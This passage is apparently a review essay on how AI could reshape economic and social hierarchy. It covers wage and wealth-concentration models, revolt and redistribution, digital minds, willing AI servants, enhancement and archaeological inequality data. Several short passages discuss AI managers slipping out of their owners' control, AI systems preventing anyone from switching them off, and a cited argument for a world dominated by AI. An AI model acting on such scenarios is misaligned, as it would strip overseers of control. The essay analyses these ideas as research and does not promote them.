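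When σ is 2, workers' wages more than double, even though they get a much smaller share of a much larger output. With σ above 1, Stiefenhofer's equation implies that wages keep rising as AI capital accumulates and only labour's share of output goes to zero. His conclusion that wages fall to zero doesn't follow from the equation.

Wages can fall when the technology itself changes. If new software halved labour's weight in the formula from 0.6 to 0.3 before firms built any new machines, wages would halve at once. Workers may therefore lose when AI becomes able to do their jobs and gain afterwards as firms build more machines, but the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

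The last column shows roughly how much a strike could reduce output. Before the number of machines increased, a walkout by half the workers would have cut output by 38% with σ at 0.5 and by 32% with σ at 2. Adding machines therefore increases the effect of a strike in the first case and halves it in the second, even though wages rise in both.

Most past evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. But these studies measured machines that needed people to run them, so they can't be used to infer the elasticity for machines that don't.

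### What people would earn if AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or "compute". For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is compute and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI makes α finite for every job, including a therapist's. It may still be so large that using a machine is a waste of compute.

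Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting growth. He proves that as compute grows without limit, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

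Y = A(Q + H)

where A is now the output that one unit of compute produces and H is all human work, measured by the compute it saves. Labour and compute simply add up, so neither needs the other. A worker's wage is the value of the compute that would replace her, and the labour share is H/(Q + H).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. At the upper estimate, ten billion people would put H, the combined computing power of human brains, at about 10²⁸. Compute would then have to grow ten-million-fold before the labour share fell to half, and another hundredfold before it fell to about 1%. Long-run wages would not fall as this happened. Supplementary jobs still done by people wouldn't change the result, because firms would automate any whose wage rose above the cost of the compute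 needed to do it.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy employers must offer them at least that much in total. But individual workers could lose heavily. If AI's abilities improve in sudden jumps and compute is plentiful, wages in a profession can drop on the day AI learns the profession's last remaining task.

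In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less confident than he is that workers would gain. They argue that the zone without AI would need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. They also object that he compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Finally, they suggest that the owners of AI companies might become so powerful politically that workers would no longer receive what their work was worth.

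That last objection matters most here because Restrepo assumes competitive pay, but his model leads to an economy in which workers would have little power to insist on it. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

Widespread automation may take a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

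### How owners' wealth pulls ahead

A low labour share would matter less if everyone owned some of the machines. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half also hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses are of little use in automated production.

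The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose, so the concentration of wealth corrected itself. Full automation would remove that correction, because machines would stay useful however many there were.

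Suppose a small group of owners holds a fifth of all wealth and that, after spending, their wealth grows by 8% a year and everyone else's by 3%. The ratio of the owners' wealth to everyone else's starts at one quarter and grows by a factor of 1.08/1.03, or about 1.0485, every year, so it doubles in about 15 years. After two doublings, or about 29 years, the owners hold half of all wealth. Their share reaches 80% after 58 years and 90% after 76.

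Fairly small changes to these assumptions can slow the process or stop it:

| Change to the example | Years until owners hold half | Owners' share in the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | nearly 100% |
| A yearly tax of 2% of owners' wealth, which the state spends | 48 | nearly 100% |
| The same tax, paid into everyone else's savings | 80 | 60% |
| A 4% tax, paid into everyone else's savings | never | 20% |
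| Everyone else puts half their savings into the owners' assets and earns the owners' return on it | 59 | nearly 100% |
| Competition cuts the owners' growth by half a point a year until it reaches 3% | never | 25% |

If everyone saved at the same rate and held the same mix of assets, the owners' share would stay at a fifth forever.

If the tax is paid into other people's savings, the owners' final share of wealth in this example is 1 − t/5%, where t is the tax rate. As the owners' share grows, so does the transfer to everyone else, until both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. Such a tax limits the owners' share more than one that the state spends, though the example assumes that nobody saves less or moves abroad because of it.

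The loop could also speed up if returns rise with wealth, because the owners' advantage would then grow each year. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, apparently because they could pay for better managers and had access to more kinds of investment. Trammell and Patel expect something similar for private companies, in which most people can't invest. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. But AI might also give small savers excellent cheap advice or make it easier to pool their money, and Trammell and Patel say they don't know which effect will be stronger.

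They estimate that even with equal returns, saving rates and tax rates, and no wealth shocks, income inequality in a fully automated economy might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Piketty was more cautious in his talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, transcribed on Amara, where he predicted high concentration of wealth but "not infinite concentration".

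AI could also widen income gaps between countries. Poor countries have grown quickly partly by bringing in machines and know-how that made their workers more productive. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) warns that AI may reverse those gains, because it tends to reduce the need for the labour and natural resources that poor countries sell, and to produce winner-takes-all markets that favour rich countries. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines replace labour completely, a country's relative income will depend roughly on how much capital per person it had at the start. Oil or minerals may help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them.

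### Would the machines keep paying?

In his reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this forecast assumes, among other things, a stable world in which families can pass on their wealth, high returns that favour large investors, and AI that can replace all labour (Zvi, in *Dos Capital*). He adds that it also assumes, though Trammell and Patel do not say so, that the universe will continue to support human beings.

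In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise the capital share considerably, but doesn't accept that it must reach 100%. He explains that people save only if the return covers the wear on their machines and rewards them for waiting. Capital can keep growing faster than labour income only if the return stays above that threshold however many machines there are. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 stops the return from falling to zero, but doesn't guarantee that it stays high enough.

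Suppose that, in this production function, the capital stock is worth three years of output and earns 40% of income, which is a return of about 13% before wear. With σ at 2, the return falls towards 5.3% as machines accumulate. If savers need 8% (5% for wear and 3% for waiting), they stop adding machines once there are nine times as many as at the start. By then the labour share has fallen from 60% to one third, but workers still matter, and a general strike would be painful.

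Better technology could remove this stopping point. If machines became twice as productive, the lowest possible return would be about 10.7%, above the 8% that savers need, and capital would never stop growing. But rapid progress also makes old machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, in which case investors would need a 33% return. Trammell and Patel report similar depreciation for AI chips but expect very high returns in an automated economy. The dispute is therefore about whether machines become more productive faster than they become obsolete, and neither essay measures this.

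In Restrepo's model, machines can replace people in every task, but labour keeps some value because a person who does the work saves compute, which costs money. Albrecht's further claim that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it is therefore too strong.

#### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht replies that such a tax might hurt workers in the decades when their labour still matters. If savers insist on the same after-tax return, they will fund fewer machines until the pre-tax return rises, and workers with fewer machines earn less.

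His warning holds in the example above. If output starts at 100, total wages are 108 by the time savers stop adding machines. A 20% tax on the return that savers get for waiting raises the return they need from 8% to 8.75%, so they end up with fewer machines. Wages fall to 92 and the tax raises only 12, so workers would lose even if the state gave them all the revenue, because they would have 104 instead of 108. This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 3% after tax, and a billionaire who saves for status or power may accept less.

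Taxes on consumption or land may do less damage, as the economist Basil Halperin pointed out in the same debate. Trammell and Patel agree that a consumption tax could equalise how much people can spend, but they prefer to redistribute capital itself because they want to spread power as well as income. They worry that capital would move abroad. At an interest rate of 5%, an investor who puts all her new investment into the lower-taxed of two countries needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other, while at 100% she needs at most a year.

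### What a revolt is worth

A government must also be willing to collect these taxes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known model of why a rich elite would agree to redistribution. In this model, as summarised in *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), the elite gives away exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolution.

Suppose that output is 100, of which the majority earns 30 and the elite 70. A revolt would destroy 40% of output and leave the other 60 to the majority. The majority will therefore revolt unless the elite concedes 30, which raises its income to 60. The elite pays, since it keeps 40 this way and would lose everything in a revolt. As a formula,

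concession = s(1 − d)Y − w, or zero if that is negative

where s is the chance that a revolt succeeds, d is the fraction of output it destroys, Y is output and w is what the majority earns anyway. Failed rebels get nothing in this version.

If AI surveillance and armed drones cut a revolt's chance of success from 100% to 50%, the majority can expect 30 on average from revolting. It already earns that much, so the concession falls to zero. Automation could have the same effect if the machines worked only for their owners, so that a revolt destroyed 70% of output.

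| Case | A revolt is worth | Concession | Majority's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| AI halves the chance of success | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wages fall to 10, revolt as strong as before | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Output doubles to 200, wages stay at 30, revolt as strong as before | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Output doubles, wages stay at 30, chance of success falls to one in ten | 12 | 0 | 30 |

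In this model, lower wages and a richer economy both make a revolt more attractive, so lower wages don't weaken the majority. People lose their leverage only if AI makes revolts fail or spoils what the winners would get. Wages and leverage may still fall together, because workers who were hard to replace also staffed the army and could bring a city to a standstill. Trammell and Patel attribute to Acemoglu and Robinson the argument that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise.

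The model assumes that each side acts as one person, knows all these numbers and cares only about income. Real revolts require people to believe that others will join in. Ova argues that personalised media make this harder, because a million people with separate news feeds can't see how many they are, as a crowd in a city square can. He also calculates that people adapt to worse living standards, so they are likely to revolt for only about four to nine years after a sudden fall. That range comes from his own model, and he supports it with a few well-known revolutions. If he is right, slow impoverishment could be safer for an elite than a sudden crash.

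#### Votes, generals and promises

Voting gives the majority another way to claim income. If voters can tax the elite, they don't need to revolt, and better repression doesn't by itself reduce what they get. But the elite may stage a coup. Suppose it would lose 20 by doing so. Voters can then take up to 20 from it in tax. If obedient AI soldiers reduce that loss to 5, voters can take only 5 before the elite does better by overthrowing the government. Trammell and Patel think automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work and many people think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

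Divisions within the elite also help the majority. When AI has cut a revolt's chance of success to one half, the elite concedes nothing. If a general who commands some of the drones joins the rebels and raises that chance to 80%, the revolt is worth 48 and the concession rises to 18. If the general demands 10 of the remaining 60 for himself, the revolt is worth 40 to the majority and the concession is 10. An elite would be safer from such a defection if its drones all obeyed one person.

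It is harder for the elite to prevent a revolt with promises of future payments. Suppose that the majority can revolt only this year, perhaps because a lost war has left the army in disarray, and that a successful revolt would bring it 600 over ten years. Even if the elite handed over its entire income this year, the majority would get 100 now and 30 in each of the next nine years, a total of 370. The elite could promise to pay more in later years, but the majority has no reason to believe that it would go on paying once the army had recovered. Acemoglu and Robinson use this commitment problem to explain why elites have sometimes extended the vote, which gives people power over future taxes as well as a payment today.

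Advanced AI could make the problem worse. If people expect automated repression to end their leverage permanently, now may be their last chance to use it, and a temporary benefit won't satisfy them. But Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might make promises easier to enforce, in which case an elite could offer a lasting income that it couldn't take back.

Trammell and Patel also think ordinary people might keep power by being able to destroy things, even when they are no longer needed for production. If the majority could credibly threaten to destroy 40 of the elite's income, the elite might pay nearly 40 to prevent it, even if the attackers would gain nothing from the destruction. They hope societies could find a much less dangerous way to share such power. A reader commenting on their essay objects that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines,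 and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to control its population more tightly. The objection seems strong, at least for biological weapons.

Redistribution in rich countries suggests that fear of revolt explains only part of what governments do. Ova reports that in 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had almost the same income inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. It's hard to believe that Finland redistributes so much more because its rich are that much more afraid of revolution. Elections, unions and ideas of fairness probably matter too, and AI might leave some of them intact.

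#### From lost leverage to oppression

When the concession falls to zero, the majority still earns 30 and nobody has harmed it. The model explains why the elite stops paying, but it gives the elite no reason to do anything worse. Oppression would require something more, such as an elite that wants the majority's land, fears its numbers or enjoys ranking above it, and acts on this through evictions, discriminatory laws or violence. Owners might also use their political power to pay workers less than their work is worth, which would be exploitation in Young's sense.

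If votes no longer count either, the majority is already dominated in Pettit's sense. The workers in Restrepo's model could be richer than workers are today and still depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever controls the compute and the police.

### Today's owners could be displaced too

These models usually treat the owners as a fixed group, but new technology has displaced ruling groups before. The blogger Beren compares today's investors to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and held most of the capital, which industry needed in enormous amounts. They still became minor players within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without a violent revolution.

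One reason was that the valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, mines and railways, which newcomers understood better. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they didn't need to give the old rich a large stake. Buying a little of everything may not protect today's investors from the same fate, because no index fund includes every start-up and the fastest-growing companies may be ones that outsiders can't buy into. Trammell and Patel add that the builders of a new technology often capture little of its value. For example, most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

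Beren thinks that the newcomers this time may be AI systems. If human owners lose 1% of their share to AI systems in each round of growth, they keep 37% of their original share after a hundred rounds and less than 1% after five hundred. Human owners would then be on the losing side of the wealth loop. But this calculation assumes that wealth moves only from people to AI systems. If AI systems also lost 1% of their share to people in each round, each group would eventually hold half.

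Trammell and Patel expect nearly the opposite. Today, new fortunes often go to founders who weren't rich before, which limits how long old families can stay ahead. If the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own, the profits from a new company go to people who already had money, and starting companies no longer creates new rich families.

The two forecasts differ mainly over whether an AI entrepreneur works for its owner or for itself. It could work for itself without a legal right to property, because managers often control companies they don't own. Beren notes that shareholders already struggle to supervise human managers, and that AI managers could be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another. Human investors might then still own the businesses on paper long after losing control of them.

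## Arguments about new ranked groups: digital minds, enhanced people and AI systems

The economic models describe how power is divided among existing groups of owners, workers and rulers. AI might also create new groups: digital minds that have experiences, people whose parents paid to enhance their intelligence, and AI systems whose judgement is given more weight than a person's. Nobody has seen such groups live together, so the arguments about them rest mainly on thought experiments and comparisons with older hierarchies.

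### Copying, speed and made-to-order wishes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the possibility that a digital mind matters morally as much as a person. Its makers could still copy it, run it faster than a human brain and choose what it wants. Each of these differences could leave digital minds ranked far below people, or give them moral claims that outweigh human ones.

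Copying software is quick if hardware is available, and a copied mind starts as an adult. An owner could delete a mind whenever a better version came out and run the new one on the same machine. If companies treated digital minds as they treat software now, enormous numbers of these minds would have short lives.

But copies also have needs, which add up. Suppose a state pays each of its 100 million citizens $12,000 a year, just enough to live on. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy one person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, a digital mind needs 120 times less than a person, or $100 a year. If 900 million digital minds join the scheme and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $1,200, which is twelve times what a digital mind needs but only a tenth of what a person needs.

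Elections have a similar problem. Suppose a country has a million human voters, 550,000 for party A and 450,000 for party B. A digital mind that supports B copies itself, doubling its numbers every day, and each copy can vote. After seventeen days there are 131,072 of these minds, and B wins by about 31,000 votes. If A's supporters copied minds too, the election would go to whichever side could pay for more hardware.

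Shulman and Bostrom expect that people would change the constitution if they could clone themselves like this, and think it might be fair to apply the same rules to digital minds, such as making the original share its one vote with its copies. Party A would then win again, but each copy would have 1/131,072 of a vote, even if it had since diverged from the original and had never asked to be copied. Giving copies full votes therefore lets the owners of hardware outvote everybody else, while denying them full votes leaves a growing class of minds under laws it has almost no say in. Sharing votes also wouldn't help much if an owner designed 131,072 slightly different minds that all preferred party B. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either regulate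 their creation or modify the principle of one person, one vote.

Speed could also expose digital minds to worse mistreatment or give them an advantage over people. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than brains, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an owner who left a mind alone in an empty simulation for eight hours would subject it to eleven months of solitary confinement. A mind negotiating against a person would have the same eleven months to prepare its next offer while she slept. Political change might speed up as well. If digital minds had one revolution per century of their own time, the people living alongside them would see ten a year.

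Finally, makers could choose what a digital mind wants. They could make it want something trivially easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist, or make it want to work without pay. They might also give it pleasures far more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". On a simple utilitarian view, people should hand everything over to such beings, even if humanity then died out.

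Many ethical theories reject that conclusion, and Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise. Digital minds might get 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01%. If digital minds made the world ten million times richer, that 0.01% would be a thousand times everything people have today. The bargain would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered people. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

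A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that Shulman and Bostrom blur the claims of one digital mind with the combined claims of many. The distinction matters for hierarchy. A million people outvoted by a billion digital minds are a minority in a democracy, provided every vote counts the same. But a digital mind whose interests count for a thousand times a person's ranks above that person, however few digital minds there are.

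### Servants who want to serve

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that people may make minds that enjoy serving them. Retrievers love to fetch because people bred them to, and nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick. Petersen imagines an intelligent robot that finds the smell of fresh laundry as rewarding as people find sex, and comes to your house hoping to do some washing. He argues that it isn't a slave, because it doesn't work against its will. He also rejects the objection that the robot has been deprived of a more fulfilling life, such as a philosopher's, because a robot designed to love philosophy would have been a different individual.

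Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees, even if the AI servants are joyful, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Most people would say that she doesn't govern her own life, yet even she has some wishes of her own, and the AI servant has none. Bales objects that the servant's makers marked it out as a subordinate and gave it its desires for their own benefit. He doesn't object to outside influence alone, since other people and events shape everyone's desires.

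Other philosophers go further. Pruss (2026) argues that it's wrong to make a digital person for any purpose, even to live its own free life, because nobody has the right to impose a purpose on a person. *New Paper in Draft* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) starts with Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service to a disabled girl. In the paper itself, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel argues that a person with self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first. If he is right, developers can't make digital persons both self-respecting and reliably safe for people, which is an argument for not making them yet.

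Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers may have no neutral default, because any way of building a mind gives it some preferences. The only reply I find in Pruss's argument is to make no digital persons.

 Bales has a partial answer, since he can accept that makers must choose and still say that they shouldn't choose servility.

Petersen's defence also covers only minds that have servile wishes from the start. He agrees that changing an existing person's wishes to make her servile would be wrong. But *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that developers can't hard-code an AI system's values at the outset. If they have to train those values in instead, and the system becomes a person before training ends, they may be doing what Petersen condemns.

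Consent protects digital minds less than it seems to. Suppose an employer offers a harsh contract to a thousand digital minds and 999 refuse. The employer then makes a million copies of the one that accepted, so 99.9% of the minds have now agreed to the contract. Bostrom and Shulman warn that market demand could turn one unusually compliant mind into "an enormous exploited underclass" in this way.

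Willing servants would still be dominated in Pettit's sense, because their owner could interfere with them at will, but they wouldn't resist. Enslaved people have run away, worked slowly and rebelled, which made slavery more expensive. An owner who could design workers who don't resist would remove much of the opposition that might have kept the loop's gain below 1.

### Human supremacy

Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, uses "human supremacy" for the view that public policy should systematically put human interests above all others. He mainly criticises the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who wrote "Robots should be slaves". Estrada sees a danger that laws will classify agents by type. He points out that societies have often refused to recognise some human beings as full persons, so a policy that reserves protection for "humans" may not protect everyone. He quotes a 1965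 magazine article that promised its readers "personal slaves again", meaning robots. The writer Ruha Benjamin remarked that the article was evidently not addressed to descendants of the people Lincoln freed.

This argument doesn't depend on robots having feelings, which is a strength. But the law already treats washing machines and people differently without putting anyone's humanity in doubt. The danger seems greater where the boundary is unclear, as it might be for a computer copy of a human brain. On the other side, Bryson and others have worried that moral concern for AI systems would leave people worse off.

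Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer that some digital minds would differ from each other more than a person differs from a cat, so treating them differently needn't be unjust. That argument wouldn't apply to a digital mind almost exactly like a human one.

### An upper class by birth

AI might speed up the biological research needed to enhance people's intelligence, health or self-control. If only the rich could afford these enhancements, they could buy abilities that their children would inherit. Their descendants could then claim to be superior by birth, as aristocracies have always done, and the claim might be true of some abilities.

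How far the advantage would grow depends partly on whom enhanced people marry. Suppose each generation of rich parents can make a genetic change that adds five points to their children's scores on a test of ability. If enhanced people marry unenhanced people, their children inherit about half of their advantage and get five new points. The advantage goes from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and never passes 10. If they marry only one another, their children inherit all of it, and the sixth generation is 30 points ahead. Suppose also that each point earns the family enough to buy its children another tenth of a point. Each generation then passes on 1.1 points for every point it has, in addition to the five new points, and the sixth generation is almost 39 points ahead. With mixed marriages, it would pass on only 0.6 points for every point, and the advantage would level off at 12.5.

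These numbers are invented, and there are good objections to the whole picture:

- The effects may be small. On a test with a standard deviation of 15, a group that is three points ahead on average overlaps almost completely with everyone else, and a random member beats a random outsider only 56% of the time. With a 30-point lead, that rises to 92%.
- Prices may fall. If everyone else can afford each improvement one generation later, the rich stay five points ahead but the gap stops growing. A child born too early for a genetic improvement can't get it afterwards, though, as she could with a drug.
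- Governments may pay for it. Bostrom and Shulman want everyone to have the option of "posthuman" development, which would take people far beyond present human limits. But public provision could also give an oppressive government influence over what its citizens are like from birth.

Another objection is that six generations take about 180 years, and AI may do most skilled work long before then. If so, the abilities that rich families had bought might no longer earn them anything. Drugs or links between brains and computers could work faster, because adults could upgrade every few years. But Shulman and Bostrom expect radical changes to a living brain to cost more than designing a digital mind from scratch. Enhanced people might therefore rank above other people but below the best digital minds.

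A ranking of worth would be more troubling than a ranking of ability. Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, think a being with greater mental capacities could have a higher moral status than people do. Others hold that human beings already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. If enhanced people convinced others of Kagan's view, they could claim that their interests should count for more, and a group that could enforce this claim would have supremacy.

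### When machines come first

An AI system's judgement could come to outrank people's without the system wanting this. In a hospital, for example, a doctor who overrules the AI might have to write a report and risk a lawsuit, while a doctor who follows it does neither. Doctors would gradually stop overruling it and lose the skill to do so, and the hospital might take this as proof that the AI's judgement is better.

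Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 3* (2022) warns that people may come to be treated as inferior to machines. It argues that people already trust their own decisions less because they are told AI makes better ones, and that manufacturers use this claim to seek exemptions from liability. So the belief that machines are superior may partly serve the companies that make them. Deferring to a better judge, such as a good doctor, isn't oppressive in itself, but it becomes a hierarchy when people can't appeal or leave.

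The same thing could happen to a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run for AI to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They also make a milder comparison, to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* is much more hopeful. It defends a peaceful transition to a world dominated by AI, arguing that nobody should discriminate against a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. It suggests that people could adapt, as aristocrats once did, and share in the new wealth. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aristocrats who lost their privileges still lived among people who needed food, clean air and somewhere to live, and AI systems might not share these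 needs.

### Ideologies without human followers

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that harmful ideologies have always needed people to believe in them, spread them and carry them out, which has limited them. When an ideology destroyed its own followers, eventually too few remained to sustain it, or their community lost out to others. If AI systems could spread and carry out an ideology, it could survive with too few human followers to sustain it on their own, and might do far more harm.

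The old limit was weaker than this may suggest, because it protected followers much better than it protected their victims. A doctrine of racial supremacy can make its believers rich, and so can last for centuries while it ruins other people's lives. But such a doctrine still needed enough believers to staff the courts, patrols and prisons. AI could remove that requirement too, so a tiny sect with enough machines might enforce a supremacy that almost nobody else believed in.

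Text that AI systems produce can end up in the training data of later ones, which could create a feedback loop. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models from other companies could slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to others, but it does not show that a pattern can spread faster than people can stop it.

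AI followers would also need computers and electricity. As long as people own these, an ideology would still need some human support, though perhaps only from one rich person. That need would disappear entirely only if the AI systems could earn enough to pay for their own computers and electricity and could prevent anyone from switching them off.

### Added once, or multiplying?

Inventing digital minds would add one new group to society. For hierarchies to multiply, each would have to make the next easier to create.

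The owner of servile minds could create such a loop by spending the profits they earn on hardware for more of them. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was that digital minds could have a combined capacity for welfare equal to a billion people's within five years of the first one. If the first mind had a human's capacity, the total would have to double every two months. But growth would slow once competition had pushed the minds' earnings down to the cost of running them. The experts were also estimating the minds' total capacity for welfare, not how badly anyone would treat them.

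Law could help oppression spread to new kinds of minds or help prevent it. Rules that let owners delete one kind of mind might be easy to extend to the next, while a court that recognised the rights of one kind would set a precedent for others.

Deliberately designing a hierarchy of digital minds may be the most worrying route to new forms of oppression. Ambedkar thought caste endured because every rank except the lowest had someone beneath it. An owner of digital minds could create middle ranks of overseers, give them just enough privilege to keep them loyal, and add another rank whenever the workers began to unite. That would make hierarchies easier to build and harder to overthrow, but their growth would be runaway only if the owner gained more from each new rank than they put into it.

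### What happened to farm animals

Factory farming is the closest precedent for much of this. Bostrom and Shulman want society to avoid "outcomes analogous to factory farming" for digital minds. Industrial methods let farmers keep far more animals at a much lower cost, mostly out of sight of the people who eat them. Estrada notes that an animal may injure its captor and escape, but it can't take part in politics unless people act for it. The industry can also depend on people with little power. Estrada gives the example of undocumented workers, who risk deportation if they report dangerous conditions.

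Digital minds could be even easier to hide, because someone could create, imprison and copy them inside a private computer. Demand for them might also be larger, since people can eat only so much meat but there is no obvious limit to how much thinking a company could use. However, digital minds could speak for themselves. Most of Caviola and Saad's experts expected a sizable number of them to claim that they had experiences or deserved legal protection, but their makers might train them not to make such claims.

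The hopeful reply is that moral concern has widened over time. Many societies that once defended slavery and legal racial discrimination have since rejected them and passed laws against cruelty to animals. Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its own models. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from basic harm within a decade of their arrival, but only limited support for full civil rights.

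But factory farming developed in countries that already had laws against cruelty to animals. Concern for animals spread, yet the number kept in bad conditions still rose, because people valued cheap meat highly and animals could not vote. Enslaved people, by contrast, fought for their own freedom. A mind designed to enjoy its servitude would be more like the animals, and would depend for help on outsiders who might see nothing wrong.

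### Is anyone there?

The arguments about oppressed digital minds may all concern beings that will never exist. Philosophers such as John Searle and Peter Godfrey-Smith doubt that computers could be conscious, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) say that AI systems with sentience and moral status might arrive soon or never. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one and a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Some of these experts came from groups that study digital minds, so the sample was probably more inclined than most people to believe in them. In a larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite, the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public also gave a 50% chance by 2050, though this agreement doesn't settle what consciousness is.

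*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without any experiences might still have moral standing because of higher capacities like those thought to give human beings their dignity. If that's right, a society that based moral standing only on feelings could wrong these systems without causing any suffering.

People could also make the opposite mistake by giving votes and incomes to machines that had no experiences or other moral claims. This would hand power to whoever designed the machines and take resources from people who can certainly suffer. The voting example works the same way whether or not the 131,072 copies have experiences.

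## What earlier technologies did to hierarchy

Many past societies acquired a technology that changed who ranked above whom, though none had digital minds or automated armies. Archaeologists and historians can measure some of what followed, which helps to show whether an advantage compounded, for how long, and what ended it.

### A thousand years of similar houses

No written records of wealth survive from the time of the first farmers, so archaeologists compare house sizes instead. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, collected the floor areas of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites around the world, covering more than 10,000 years. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each site and dated the site by how long farming had been common in the area.

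| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

House sizes probably understate differences in wealth, and different regions dominate different rows (Britain supplies 157 of the 241 sites in the fourth). Even so, farming seems to have made little difference to inequality for a long time. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, looked separately at crops, herding and the use of animals for ploughing and pulling. They found no robust rise in inequality in the 2,000 years after any of these became common, though they had few sites in some regions, such as the Andes.

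Inequality rose later, as villages became part of larger networks with towns and capitals. Villages outside these networks kept a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 or less, whether or not people farmed there. Households at the centre of a network could profit from trade, tribute and political influence. Good land also ran short, so a family that already had some could pass on a lasting advantage.

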